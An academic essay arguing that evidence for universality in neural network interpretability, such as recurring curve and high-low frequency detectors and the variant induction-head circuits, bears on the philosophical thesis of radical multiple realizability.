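# The universality hypothesis in interpretability as evidence against radical multiple realizability

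## Multiple realizability and universality: the two claims and how they meet

Multiple realizability is the thesis that a single higher-level kind, such as pain or memory, can have different lower-level mechanisms in different systems. Philosophers have argued over it since the 1960s, mostly because it seems to rule out reducing psychology to neuroscience. The universality hypothesis comes from mechanistic interpretability, a young branch of machine learning that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. According to the hypothesis, independently trained networks form analogous features and circuits, meaning similar internal parts with similar connections between them.

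Although multiple realizability gives reason to expect some variety beneath a shared function and universality gives reason to expect sameness, the two claims are compatible in most of their forms. This is because philosophers usually have very unlike systems in mind (a human, an octopus, a computer), while interpretability researchers compare closely related networks. Universality conflicts with a stronger thesis, radical multiple realizability, which holds that realizers differ even among systems of the same kind, within one system over time, or within one system at one moment. Networks are unusually well suited to testing this thesis because a researcher can train the same design many times and inspect every number inside each copy.

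Realization is the relation between a function or higher-level state and the lower-level mechanism, or realizer, that carries it out. A kind, in this debate, is a grouping that a science uses in its explanations and laws. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives memory as an example of one kind with two realizers, since humans remember with the hippocampus and bees with their mushroom bodies, which are very different structures. Water is the usual contrast, since all water is H2O and all H2O is water. Philosophers also distinguish multiple realizability, which concerns what is possible, from multiple realization, which means that different realizers actually exist. Imaginary cases, such as silicon androids and Martians full of green slime, can support only the claim about possibility. Trained networks actually exist, so they bear primarily on multiple realization.

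### Putnam's argument and Fodor's extension

Multiple realizability was first used against the mind-brain identity theory of the 1950s, which held that sensations are brain processes in the way that water is H2O. In a 1967 paper reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975), Hilary Putnam objected that an identity theorist has to specify a physical-chemical state such that any organism is in pain if and only if it has a brain of a suitable structure and that brain is in that state. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to be capable of the state, and the match would have to hold as a matter of natural law for any extraterrestrial life that feels pain. The theory also covers every psychological state, so it is false if even one, such as hunger, has different physical correlates in mammals and octopuses. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that such a case exists.

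The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* entry puts the argument in a form close to this:

1. Distinct physical kinds can realize at least some mental kinds.
2. If distinct physical kinds can realize a mental kind, then that mental kind is not identical to any one of them.
3. So at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

The argument is valid, so a critic must reject a premise. The second premise rests on the logic of identity, under which one thing cannot be identical to several different things. An identity theorist could try to avoid this premise by joining all the realizers with "or" and calling the result a single physical state, but Putnam dismissed this move as ad hoc and not worth taking seriously.

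The first premise is empirical, and Putnam conceded that parallel evolution might lead everywhere to one physical correlate of pain, though he called this an ambitious hypothesis. He gave the example of octopus and mammal eyes, which evolved separately and from different kinds of cells but, in his view, ended up with virtually identical structures. The example is open to dispute, because the two eyes have different visual pigments, retinas and ways of focusing light, as the philosopher Mark Couch pointed out in 2004. But interpretability researchers now investigate in networks the possibility Putnam left open, that a shared task might push separate systems towards one structure.

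Putnam proposed functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever state plays a certain role between sensory inputs, other internal states and behavior. He observed that similar behavior gives some reason to suspect similar functional organization, and a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details. He later turned multiple realizability against functionalism too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to hold that systems in different computational states can share a mental kind. This later claim is closer to the research on networks, where the differences at issue are computational. Two networks can run on identical chips and still compute the same outputs by different steps.

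In 1974, Jerry Fodor extended Putnam's argument from psychology to all the special sciences, meaning every science other than fundamental physics. His target was a model of reduction associated with Ernest Nagel, in which scientists reduce a higher-level theory by deriving its laws from those of a lower-level theory. The two theories use different vocabularies, so the derivation needs bridge laws to connect them. Suppose psychology contains the law that pain causes avoidance, and neuroscience the law that brain state B causes brain state C. Given two bridge laws, "x is in pain if and only if x is in B" and "x avoids something if and only if x is in C", the psychological law follows from the neural one. But if pain is realized by B1 in mammals, B2 in octopuses and so on, the first bridge law becomes "x is in pain if and only if x is in B1 or B2 or B3...". Fodor thought it overwhelmingly unlikely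 that such a disjunction would name a kind in any physical science or appear in that science's laws.

Fodor's best-known example is Gresham's law in economics, which says that bad money drives out good. The law generalizes about monetary exchanges, which people make with strings of wampum, dollar bills and signatures on checks. A physical description that covered all of these would be a long list of unrelated items. Fodor wrote that it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if monetary exchange coincided with a physical kind (quoted in Polger and Shapiro, *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*). He did not deny that each exchange is a physical event. This weaker position, token physicalism, holds that every particular occurrence (token) is physical, although its type need not match any physical type.

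Both halves of the argument have drawn objections. Robert Richardson replied in 1979 that Nagel's model requires only one-way bridge laws ("if x is in B1, then x is in pain"), and each of several realizers can have its own such law. This weakens the case against reduction but not the case against identity. Polger and Shapiro object to the example of Gresham's law. People hoard sound coins and spend worn or clipped ones because the metal matters, so the law does depend on the physical vehicles of exchange. They add that a description that leaves out physical detail need not pick out one kind with many realizers. Describing water as "the stuff that fills the oceans", for example, does not give it a second realizer. Claims that two networks "do the same thing" need the same caution, because almost any two networks perform the same task if the task is described loosely enough.

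Philosophers have used multiple realizability to defend two kinds of autonomy for the special sciences. Ontological autonomy means that higher-level kinds are not identical to any lower-level kinds. Methodological autonomy means that scientists can and must study the higher level without studying its realizers. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued for methodological autonomy in 1984 with the example of a pedestrian in the United States who sees a car crash, runs to a telephone and dials 9 and then 1. An observer who knows what the pedestrian believes and intends can predict the next digit. A physiologist who tracks only neurons and muscles has no comparable generalization to predict from, because people can learn the emergency number, notice an accident and press a key through indefinitely many physical sequences.

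A philosopher can accept one kind of autonomy and reject the other. Ken Aizawa and Carl Gillett find multiple realization at every level from proteins to social interaction, but they argue that vision researchers do better when psychology and neuroscience develop together. Evidence about realizers may therefore count against one kind of autonomy but not the other.

### The radical version and its four scopes

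David Lewis replied to Putnam in 1969 that identity claims are tacitly restricted to a domain. "The winning lottery number is 03" and "the winning lottery number is 61" are consistent if they refer to different weeks. In the same way, pain can be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. Jaegwon Kim later built on this idea with local reductions, which identify a higher-level kind with a lower-level kind only within one type of structure. This reply requires a uniform realizer within each domain, and radical multiple realizability denies that there is one.

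According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, radical multiple realizability draws on the work of three philosophers. Ned Block argued in 1978 that if psychologists narrowed their kinds until each one matched a single neural kind, they would lose most of the generalizations that hold across realizers. In 1993 Ronald Endicott added evidence of plasticity in individual human brains, where trauma, changing task demands and ordinary development can all lead different neural structures to serve the same function. Terence Horgan gave the thesis its most extreme wording the same year, when he wrote, "Multiple realizability might well begin at home." For all anyone knew, he said, the mental states that people attribute to one another might have radically different neural realizers across humans, within one person, and even within one person given the structure of their nervous system at a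 single moment. He stressed that nobody knew whether this was true.

His sentence combines claims that need separate evidence. The table lists four scopes, each with a case from brains and its nearest counterpart in artificial networks.

| Scope | In brains | In networks |
|---|---|---|
| Across individuals of one kind | Two people perform the same mental function by different neural mechanisms | Two networks of one design, trained on the same data from different random starting points, perform a task by different circuits |
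| Within one individual | One person relies on different brain areas in different performances of a task | One network handles different inputs to a single task by different circuits |
| Over time | A brain reorganizes in development or after damage and keeps the function | A network replaces one circuit with another in the course of training and keeps the function |
| At a single moment | One nervous system, with its structure fixed, has more than one possible realizer for the same state | One trained network, with its weights frozen, contains two circuits that each suffice for the function |

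These claims are largely independent. For example, all humans might share one neural design that contains two mechanisms for the same job. Convergence between people would then be complete, but each person would still show multiple realization at a single moment.

The evidence from brains is weaker than some of the literature suggests. In the case of change over time, people who recover speech or movement after brain damage typically perform worse than before, so it is unclear whether the new structure realizes the same function or a similar but inferior one. For variation between people and within one person, Carrie Figdor drew in 2010 on neuroimaging studies in which different brain areas are active during the same task. Neuroscientists discuss such results under the heading of degeneracy, the capacity of structurally different elements to do the same job. Figdor concluded that multiple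 realization is a viable empirical hypothesis, but that only some cases of degeneracy are cases of it. A brain scan shows where activity occurs, and two people could carry out the same computation in different patches of tissue. Determining whether the computations differ would require identifying the mechanism itself, which nobody can yet do for a human thought.

### Features, circuits and two strengths of universality

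Researchers can at least inspect the mechanism of an artificial neural network. The network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Typically, each neuron multiplies each output from the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple function, commonly one that turns negative totals into zero. The weights determine what the network does. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in many small steps to reduce the network's errors on a body of data. A seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. When a researcher repeats a run with only the seed changed, the second network usually ends up with different weights. It may still have the same mechanism, because many different settings of the weights can amount to the same computation.

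Interpretability researchers therefore describe networks in larger units. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed two, features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as the activity of a single neuron or as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them, which together compute something. For example, the team found a neuron that detects cars in one image-recognition network. Its incoming weights connect it to earlier features for windows and wheels, so that windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom increase its activity. Researchers can work out a small procedure for recognizing a car from these weights.

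The third "speculative claim" in "Zoom In" is universality, the claim that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Olah and colleagues based it on a few low-level visual features, such as curve detectors, which they had seen in several vision networks of different design. They called this evidence anecdotal. Better evidence would require characterizing the same features over several layers in many models, and then showing that the weights between those features have the same structure in each. Correlated activity is not enough, since a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies will tend to respond to the same pictures. The paper also compares a world without universality to one in which every species has cells with entirely different organelles and proteins, so that a biologist could hardly study cells in general. Putnam expected the realizers of mental states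 to differ between species. The radical thesis would correspond to a stranger world, in which cells differed in this way between members of one species, or even within a single animal.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, split the hypothesis into two. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits recur in all similarly trained networks. Weak universality is the claim that networks draw on a common family of solutions, but which of those solutions a given network uses is somewhat arbitrary. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, draw much the same distinction and name seeds, training settings and architecture choices as sources of the variation.

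Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to combine permutations. Each network receives two ways of reordering five objects and must give the single reordering that results from applying both. Mathematicians can write permutations as matrices in several basic ways, known as irreducible representations, and can combine two permutations by multiplying their matrices. The researchers concluded that all their networks used a procedure of this kind. But across 50 seeds, with the data and architecture held fixed, the networks differed in which representations they used and how many. The researchers took these results as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

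Strong universality would, if true, rule out radical multiple realizability at the first scope, across individuals of one kind. Whether weak universality conflicts with the radical thesis depends on how that thesis is worded. If it requires only that realizers differ, a mathematical family whose members vary from seed to seed satisfies it. If it requires that realizers have nothing important in common, as Fodor claims of wampum and checks, then their membership in one such family counts against it. Much of the disagreement over the experimental results stems from this choice of wording.

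### The argument from universality

The case against the radical thesis can take the following form:

1. If realizers vary radically, then independently trained networks that perform the same function should differ in mechanism.
2. Independently trained networks that perform the same function often do not differ in mechanism.
3. So realizers do not vary radically.

Kim and John Bickle made a similar argument about brains in the 1990s. They reasoned that if radical multiple realization were common, neuroscientists could not learn about human vision from macaques or expect brain scans of different people to agree. Since those methods work, they concluded that the realizers of psychological kinds vary less than many philosophers suppose. Responding to a related argument, Aizawa objected that scientists can learn from comparing brains even where the realizers differ, so the success of the methods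 proves little. This objection applies less to work on artificial neural networks, because researchers compare the mechanisms directly instead of inferring their similarity from a method's success. But a conclusion about minds also requires the premise that these networks resemble brains in the respects that matter.

As it stands, the argument is probabilistic. Horgan's thesis was about what is possible, and no number of matching networks can show that a different mechanism is impossible. But a single clear divergence is enough to show that multiple realization occurs. The argument is therefore best read as a claim about how common radical variation is. Its first premise also needs support, because a function might permit a hundred mechanisms while the training procedure nearly always finds the same one. The agreement between networks would then be better evidence about the training procedure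 than about the function.

The second premise depends on grain, which is how finely one sorts mechanisms into types, for instance by weights, by circuit, by algorithm or by input and output. Practically any two separately trained networks differ if sorted by exact weights, but any two that give the same answers are alike if sorted by input and output. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in 1999 that defenders of multiple realizability describe minds coarsely and brains finely, which almost automatically produces one mental kind with many realizers. Defenders of universality can make the opposite mistake and describe networks so coarsely that they are bound to match.

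Retrained networks of one architecture have hardly any bearing on Putnam's original comparison. He compared mammals with molluscs, and others extended the comparison to machines. He claimed that systems built so differently can share a mental kind. He could accept that every human brain realizes pain in exactly the same way, or that every network of a given design learns exactly the same circuit, without giving up a premise. Finding one feature in several designs of vision network changes this little, because all of them are artificial networks trained in broadly similar ways. The radical thesis, however, concerns variation that remains once the type of structure is fixed. Networks that share their architecture, data and task and differ only in their seeds isolate this kind of variation. Comparing such networks bears most directly on the first of the four scopes. For the other three, researchers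 have to look inside a single network or follow one through its training.

In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Polger and Shapiro proposed a test for when a difference in mechanism is a difference in realizer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, two systems must perform relevantly the same function in relevantly different ways, and the differences must contribute to the sameness of the function, not merely to differences in it. Two corkscrews of different colors fail the test, and so, on Shapiro's view, do a steel one and an aluminum one, because both pull corks by the same means. Ferrets whose optic nerves were surgically redirected to the auditory cortex fail for another reason. They see markedly worse than normal ferrets, so the difference in their brains goes with a difference in function. The test leaves room for judgment. According to the encyclopedia, Polger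 and Shapiro denied in 2012 that camera eyes and compound eyes are a case of multiple realization, then accepted in 2016, with revised criteria, that they are. Two neural networks that hold the same features in differently numbered neurons are like the corkscrews of different colors, and two that make different errors may not share a function. A better candidate is a pair of networks that give the same answers by different calculations, as the "clock" and "pizza" methods of modular addition appear to do.

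## Curve detectors and other recurring visual features

Much of the early evidence for universality comes from networks that classify photographs. Olah and colleagues worked mainly on InceptionV1, which Google researchers introduced in 2014 and trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. Each neuron takes its input from a small window of the image, and the network applies each set of weights, such as a curve detector, at every position.

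### How InceptionV1 detects a curve

The curve detectors that the team studied most closely are in an early layer called mixed3b. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each detector prefers one orientation, and together they cover all 360 degrees.

A detector's main inputs are simpler curve detectors and line detectors earlier in the network. Between each early curve detector and each later one there is a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each position in the later detector's window. Take a later detector that responds to arches, the shape of the top of a circle. The circuit that Olah and colleagues describe would then work as follows:

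1. Early detectors for arches excite it. Their positive weights lie along the line of the arch, and the weights around that line are zero or slightly negative. In effect, the later detector adds up the evidence for a short curve at each point along a longer one.
2. Early detectors for slightly tilted arches also excite it, but more strongly on one side. An arch that tilts to the left fits the left end of the large arch better than the right end.
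3. Early detectors for the opposite shape, a bowl, inhibit it at every point along the arch.
4. The detector for the next orientation has the same pattern of weights, rotated to match. The team calls a circuit with this symmetry equivariant.

Many smaller weights also feed into the detectors, and the researchers did not work out what all of them do.

They gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves. Four concern the neurons' behavior. When researchers adjust an image of noise to make a detector as active as possible, they get a curve. The ImageNet photographs that activate the detector most contain curves in the expected orientation, while those that activate it moderately contain flawed or misaligned ones. Artificially drawn curves near its preferred orientation activate it, but straight lines and sharp corners do not activate it strongly. When researchers gradually rotate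 a photograph that activates one detector, that detector's activity fades and the detector for the next orientation becomes active.

The other three arguments concern the wiring. The incoming weights amount to a procedure for detecting curves, as described above. The later neurons that use the detectors respond to shapes that contain curves, such as circles and spirals. Finally, the team set all the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, following the procedure they had found. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this replacement on drawn curves and found that it approximates the original neurons across a range of radii and orientations.

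Olah and colleagues accept that a detector might also respond, rarely or weakly, to something other than curves. More important for multiple realizability, the hand-written circuit shows only that its procedure is sufficient to detect curves. Another procedure might work equally well, and only a comparison with other networks can show whether training tends to produce the same procedure.

### A feature that nobody expected

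Researchers might have guessed in advance that a vision network would detect curves. Neuroscientists had already found curve detectors in the visual cortex of animals, and an engineer designing a vision system by hand might well include them. When researchers report curve detectors in many networks, one might therefore suspect that they tend to find features they already have names for.

High-low frequency detectors are less open to this suspicion. Spatial frequency measures how rapidly brightness varies across an image, so fine texture has a high frequency and a smooth or blurred surface has a low one. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss et al., 2021) describes fifteen neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to high frequency on one side of their window and low frequency on the other. Photographs that activate them typically show a textured object in focus, such as the feathers on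 a hummingbird's head, against a blurred background. The next layer uses these neurons mainly to find the boundaries of objects. Of the 20 neurons in that layer with the strongest connections to the detectors, eight detect boundaries of some kind.

The team had not expected such a feature, so they probably did not project it onto the network. When the same odd feature turns up in a second network, the match is harder to attribute to the researchers' own categories. But once the team had described the feature in InceptionV1, they knew what to look for elsewhere. The feature also has an obvious source in the training data shared by all networks trained on photographs, because cameras often blur the background.

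Schubert and colleagues also worked out how InceptionV1 builds the detectors. They considered at least two designs. The network might assemble them from parts that already have an orientation, or it might place general high-frequency and low-frequency detectors, which ignore orientation, on opposite sides of the window. The weights mostly fit the second design. The neurons most strongly connected to the detectors fall into two clusters, one for high-frequency textures and one for low-frequency textures, and the same two clusters supply the whole family. The team then used matrix factorization, which summarizes a large table of weights as a few recurring patterns, and found one component that responds to high frequencies and another that responds to low frequencies, both largely regardless of orientation.

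### Recurring features and recurring circuits

Olah and colleagues reported both kinds of detector in AlexNet, VGG19, several versions of Inception and residual networks, which differ considerably in depth and in how their layers connect. They also saw such features in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes rather than objects, and in plain convolutional networks they trained from scratch on ImageNet. They called this evidence anecdotal. They did not report how many networks they examined, and they left open whether low-level visual features are unusual in recurring across networks or typical of features in general.

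Finding the same feature in many networks and finding the same circuit in them are evidence about different functions. If the function is classifying photographs, curve detectors are part of the mechanism, and finding them in many networks is evidence of a partly shared realizer. But detecting curves is also a function, and its realizer is the circuit that computes the feature. Two networks could both detect curves by different calculations. As of 2020, the team had shown the curve feature in other networks but the curve circuit only in InceptionV1.

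Schubert and colleagues found individual high-low frequency detector neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, a residual network. In these networks and in InceptionV1, the detectors appear at nearly the same relative depth, 29 to 33 percent of the way through the layers. The team also found candidates in a version of AlexNet trained on scenes. They repeated the factorization in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, and each time obtained one high-frequency and one low-frequency component, with nearly mirror-image weights. All three networks thus build the feature from the same two components as InceptionV1, even though another construction was conceivable.

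This is evidence that a circuit recurs, but the comparison covers only a short stretch of the network, the feature's inputs from an earlier layer. The team traced how later layers use the feature for InceptionV1 alone. They also set the method to return the two strongest components in each network, so the finding is what those components respond to, not their number.

### Networks that differ only in their seeds

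The comparisons so far are between networks of different design. They show that a feature can survive a change of architecture, but not how much varies when only the random seed changes. Li, Yosinski and colleagues had already studied that question in *Convergent Learning* (2015). They trained four networks with the same AlexNet-based architecture on the same ImageNet data, starting from different random weights. All four classified between 58.65 and 58.84 percent of the validation images correctly.

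The researchers recorded each neuron's responses to the validation images and correlated them with those of every neuron in the same layer of another network. A correlation of 1 means the responses of two neurons rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The table gives the share of neurons in one network that did not correlate above 0.5 with any neuron in the same layer of a second network.

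| Convolutional layer | Neurons in the layer | Share with no counterpart above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

Even in the first layer, the correlation with the best counterpart ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. Measuring similarity by mutual information instead gave much the same results. Li and colleagues concluded that networks learn some features reliably and others only sometimes.

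They then tested whether groups of neurons match better than single ones. For each neuron in one network, they looked for a weighted sum of neurons in the other that would predict its activity, with a penalty for using many neurons. An average of 4.7 neurons gave a fairly good prediction in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. The two networks seem to represent much of the same information in these layers but divide it differently among neurons. For example, four neurons in one network and three in the other respond to green objects. For the three later layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty. The researchers could not tell whether the networks differed there or their method had failed to find the relationship.

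These results count against strong universality if one compares networks neuron by neuron. But two networks can share a feature even when their individual neurons don't match. Suppose two networks each have ten curve detectors spaced 36 degrees apart, with one set shifted by 18 degrees. No detector would have an exact partner, but both networks would cover every orientation and might use the same circuit. Schubert and colleagues noticed a mild version of this pattern in high-low frequency detectors, whose preferred orientations vary slightly between networks while each family still covers the full circle.

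*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) gives another reason to compare families instead of single neurons. It applies a method for finding groups of directions that belong together to the curve detectors in InceptionV1. As a curve turns through 360 degrees, the combined activity of the detectors traces a closed loop. A single group recovered the whole loop, and the paper concludes that individual neurons give only a "fractured view" of it. If the loop is the real feature, a neuron-by-neuron comparison will understate how much two networks agree. The curve analysis covers only one network, so it suggests what to compare across networks but does not test whether they agree.

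Four networks with equal accuracy may still misclassify different photographs. If so, they might not perform the same function, and might therefore fail Polger and Shapiro's test for multiple realization. This makes the mismatches in the later layers weak evidence for the radical thesis, although they do count against the claim that every network learns the same features.

### Transformers and larger comparisons

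The shared architecture of convolutional networks favors detectors for small local patterns, because each neuron takes input from a small window and the network applies the same weights at every position. Vision transformers have less of this structure. They divide an image into patches and use attention, which lets each patch take in information from any other.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) nevertheless reports curve detectors in a vision transformer. Because neurons in transformers often respond to several unrelated things, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activity using a few active features at a time. They labelled about 6,600 features by hand across three models. In the second layer of one model, they found features that each respond to curves at a particular angle and together cover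 all angles. They were specifically checking for this known feature, so the result is a confirmation rather than an independent discovery.

Finding curve detectors in the transformer makes it less likely that they are a by-product of convolution. But a shared feature does not guarantee a shared circuit. Attention combines information from different positions using weights that depend on the image, whereas InceptionV1 uses a fixed grid of weights. If the transformer detects curves by relevantly different steps, curve detection is multiply realized even though the feature is universal.

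*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, 2026) examines features on a much larger scale, across 162 vision models. It breaks down each model's pattern of similarities between objects into a small set of dimensions and estimates how often each dimension reappears in other models. Some dimensions recur widely, and these are easier to interpret and depend more on the conceptual content of images than dimensions specific to particular models. This suggests that recurrence is not confined to simple features such as edges and curves. However, the method measures which objects a model represents as similar, and two models can have the same pattern of similarities but compute it differently.

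### High-low frequency detectors and the mouse brain

In 2020 Olah and colleagues proposed a more demanding test. If researchers used artificial networks to predict an unknown feature and then found it in a brain, this would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Some neuroscientists had suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, found something similar in the part of the mouse cortex that first processes visual input. They showed awake mice 5,100 photographs while recording the activity of thousands of neurons. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any image. They used these networks to generate 20 images for each neuron that were as different from one another as possible, but were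 each predicted to produce at least 85 percent of the response to the image that excites the neuron most. When they showed the mice such images the next day, the same neurons responded on average about 75 percent as strongly as they did to their most exciting image.

For many neurons, the generated images had two parts. One part always contained the same pattern, while the other could contain any section of a particular texture. For about three quarters of the neurons analyzed, the textured part had the higher spatial frequency. Ding and colleagues say that this arrangement "closely parallels" the high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks. They also tested the modelled neurons on bird photographs, with the bird and the background replaced by striped patterns. For 99 percent of the neurons, the section that activated the neuron most contained a boundary between the two. In 39 percent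 of cases, the two sides differed only in spatial frequency.

The resemblance is striking, partly because the method did not assume what the neurons would respond to, but it is only approximate. The mouse neurons tolerate shifts of the texture on only one side, which is not part of the definition of a high-low frequency detector. The test with striped patterns also used the models instead of living mice. Since the models are convolutional networks, they might have introduced some of the similarity. The researchers reduced this worry by showing generated images to the real neurons and by obtaining similar images from a model with a different architecture.

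Ding and colleagues also examined a separate map of connections in the mouse cortex, which covered 706 connected pairs of neurons, with 19 neurons sending the signals. The receiving neurons tended to tolerate more variation in the image than the neurons that sent them signals. The team did not show that the two-part neurons combine high-frequency inputs on one side with low-frequency inputs on the other, as InceptionV1 does, so the study does not establish a shared circuit. They expect more complete maps to allow finer tests of how several inputs jointly shape these neurons.

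The mouse result bears on Putnam's original argument because a mouse and an artificial network are physically very different. Putnam could cite it in his favor. If both systems detect the same contrast in frequency, then one kind of feature has both a biological and an electronic realizer. A critic would have to reply that the relevant realizer is the arrangement of the circuit, whatever its material, and that both systems share this arrangement, though nobody has yet shown that they do.

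### What the visual cases establish

There is good evidence that some feature detectors recur across architectures and datasets. This is hard to reconcile with a version of the radical thesis on which image classifiers have nothing important in common internally. It does not establish strong universality, because researchers selected the best-known examples by hand and because Li and colleagues found many neurons without a counterpart even in networks that differed only in their random seed. Both findings fit the view that networks share a core set of features and vary in the rest.

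There is much less evidence that circuits recur across networks. The main positive case is the high-low frequency detector, which four networks build from the same two components. The weights of curve detectors have been described in detail only in InceptionV1. The visual cases therefore give the argument from universality some support when the function is classifying photographs, but very little when it is detecting a curve.

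## Induction heads: the same function from more than one circuit

Researchers have worked out in detail the circuit behind the induction head, a component of language models that continues a pattern from earlier in a text. Models can produce this behavior with more than one circuit, which makes it a useful test of what universality claims mean.

These models are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token's position, they keep a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position it computes a query, compares it with a key from each position it can attend to (in most language models, only the current and earlier ones), and copies information from the positions whose keys match best.

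### How a model continues "A B ... A"

Suppose a text contains the tokens A B, perhaps a first name and a surname, and later A again. The usual circuit predicts B in four steps, using two heads in different layers:

1. At the position of B, a head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before it and copies that token's identity. The residual stream at B now also records that A came before.
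2. At the second A, the induction head computes a query from the current token, A.
3. The head computes its keys from what the earlier head wrote, so the query matches the position whose preceding token was A. That is the position of B.
4. The head copies B to the current position, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

Researchers call this K-composition because one head's output feeds into another's keys. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described it in a 2021 paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online interpretability series. In the two-layer model they analyzed most closely, K-composition was the only significant way heads combined. The circuit works for any A and B, including random tokens, so it is a general procedure rather than a memorized table of word pairs. It needs two layers because a single ordinary head cannot make the key at B depend on the token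 before B.

### The evidence from 34 models

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training. Most were small, with one to six layers. Some of these had only attention layers, and others also had the MLPs (fully connected layers of neurons) found in a standard transformer. Six full-scale models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

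The researchers could not trace the circuit in the larger models, so they defined induction heads by behavior. To measure prefix matching, they gave each model a sequence of 25 random tokens, repeated four times, and recorded how strongly each head attended to the tokens that had followed the current token in earlier repeats. To measure copying, they checked whether the head raised the probability of the token it attended to. A head that does both counts as an induction head, whatever circuit produces this behavior. Because the tokens are random, a head cannot score well by relying on which words usually go together.

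In every model with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly early in training, typically after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In-context learning, the ability to predict better by using earlier parts of the text, improved over the same period. Olsson and colleagues measured it by comparing the model's error on the 500th token of a text with its error on the 50th. The gap grew from less than 0.15 nats (a logarithmic unit of prediction error) to about 0.4, then stayed there. One-layer models formed no induction heads and showed little in-context learning.

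This timing is correlational evidence, and the researchers point out a possible confound. Models might learn a general ability to combine heads across layers at this stage. Other mechanisms would then form alongside induction heads and could account for some of the improvement.

The causal evidence comes mainly from small models. When the researchers deleted individual heads from small attention-only models, they found that almost all in-context learning depended on the induction heads. Deletion is harder to interpret in models with MLPs, and it can understate a head's importance if another head performs a similar function or takes over. The team also changed the architecture so that each token's key was a weighted average of its own key and the previous token's, with a learned weight. With these "smeared" keys, even one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed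 it earlier. The researchers ran no deletion experiments on the full-scale models and had at most 15 snapshots of their training, so the evidence that induction heads account for most of these models' in-context learning is largely correlational.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research checked the mechanism in a comment published with the paper. He replaced each head's attention with an idealized version and measured how much of the performance lost by deleting the head was restored. For the earlier head, perfect attention to the previous token restored 99 percent. For the induction head, a simple rule of attending to exact matches, and otherwise to the first token, restored about 65 percent. Allowing matches on two preceding tokens restored another 10 percent. The four-step account therefore describes the earlier head well but leaves out part of what the induction head does.

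### A second circuit: pointer arithmetic

Olsson and colleagues also reported evidence of a different mechanism in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They called it "pointer arithmetic", because it works with the location of a token instead of its identity. Suppose the first A is at position 7 and B is at position 8. The prediction then goes as follows:

1. At the second A, a head in an earlier layer attends to the first A, because the two tokens are the same, and copies its position, 7.
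2. The induction head shifts this position forward by one and uses the result, 8, as its query.
3. The key at each position carries that position's own number, so the query matches position 8, where B is.
4. The head copies B and raises its probability as the next token.

This is Q-composition, since the earlier head contributes to the query and not to the keys. In both circuits, the induction head attends to B and copies it. But the previous-token circuit first adds the identity of the preceding token at B's position, while the pointer circuit finds the earlier A and then moves forward one position.

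Whether a model can use the pointer circuit depends on how it represents position. GPT-2 adds positional information to the residual stream, so one head can copy it for another to use. The models that Olsson and colleagues trained do not add it there, so they cannot use the pointer circuit. Neither can models with rotary attention, a common alternative that builds position into the comparison of queries and keys. The tutorial *Induction heads—illustrated* adds that pointer circuits seem to form less easily than previous-token circuits, though it attributes much of this to architecture.

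A transformer might also compute token positions internally. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) proves that a three-layer transformer can perform induction without any positional encoding, drawing on an earlier result that a single block can recover each token's position. The proof shows that such a network is possible but gives no reason to think that training would produce one.

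### A circuit for filling gaps

Diffusion language models need another circuit. They start with masked (hidden) tokens and fill them in over several rounds, using text on both sides, rather than writing from left to right. At a masked position, the model cannot use the current token as a query because that is the token it has to predict.

Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained small diffusion models and worked out the circuit they learned. In the first layer, one head writes the identity of the left neighbor into each position, and another writes that of the right neighbor. Heads in the next layer compare the neighbors of the masked token with those of other tokens, attend to the best match, and copy it. The first-layer heads contribute to both the query and the keys, so this circuit combines Q-composition and K-composition. It works equally well whether the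 matching passage comes before or after the masked token.

The table summarizes the variants, including the smeared-key models.

| Circuit | What happens first | What the induction head matches | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | A head records at B that A came before | The current token with each position's preceding token | Small attention-only models; also the basic pattern reported in large models |
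| Pointer | A head copies the position of the first A to the second A | That position plus one with each position's own number | GPT-2 |
| Smeared-key | The architecture blends each key with the one before | The current token with each position's preceding token | Models modified for the experiment |
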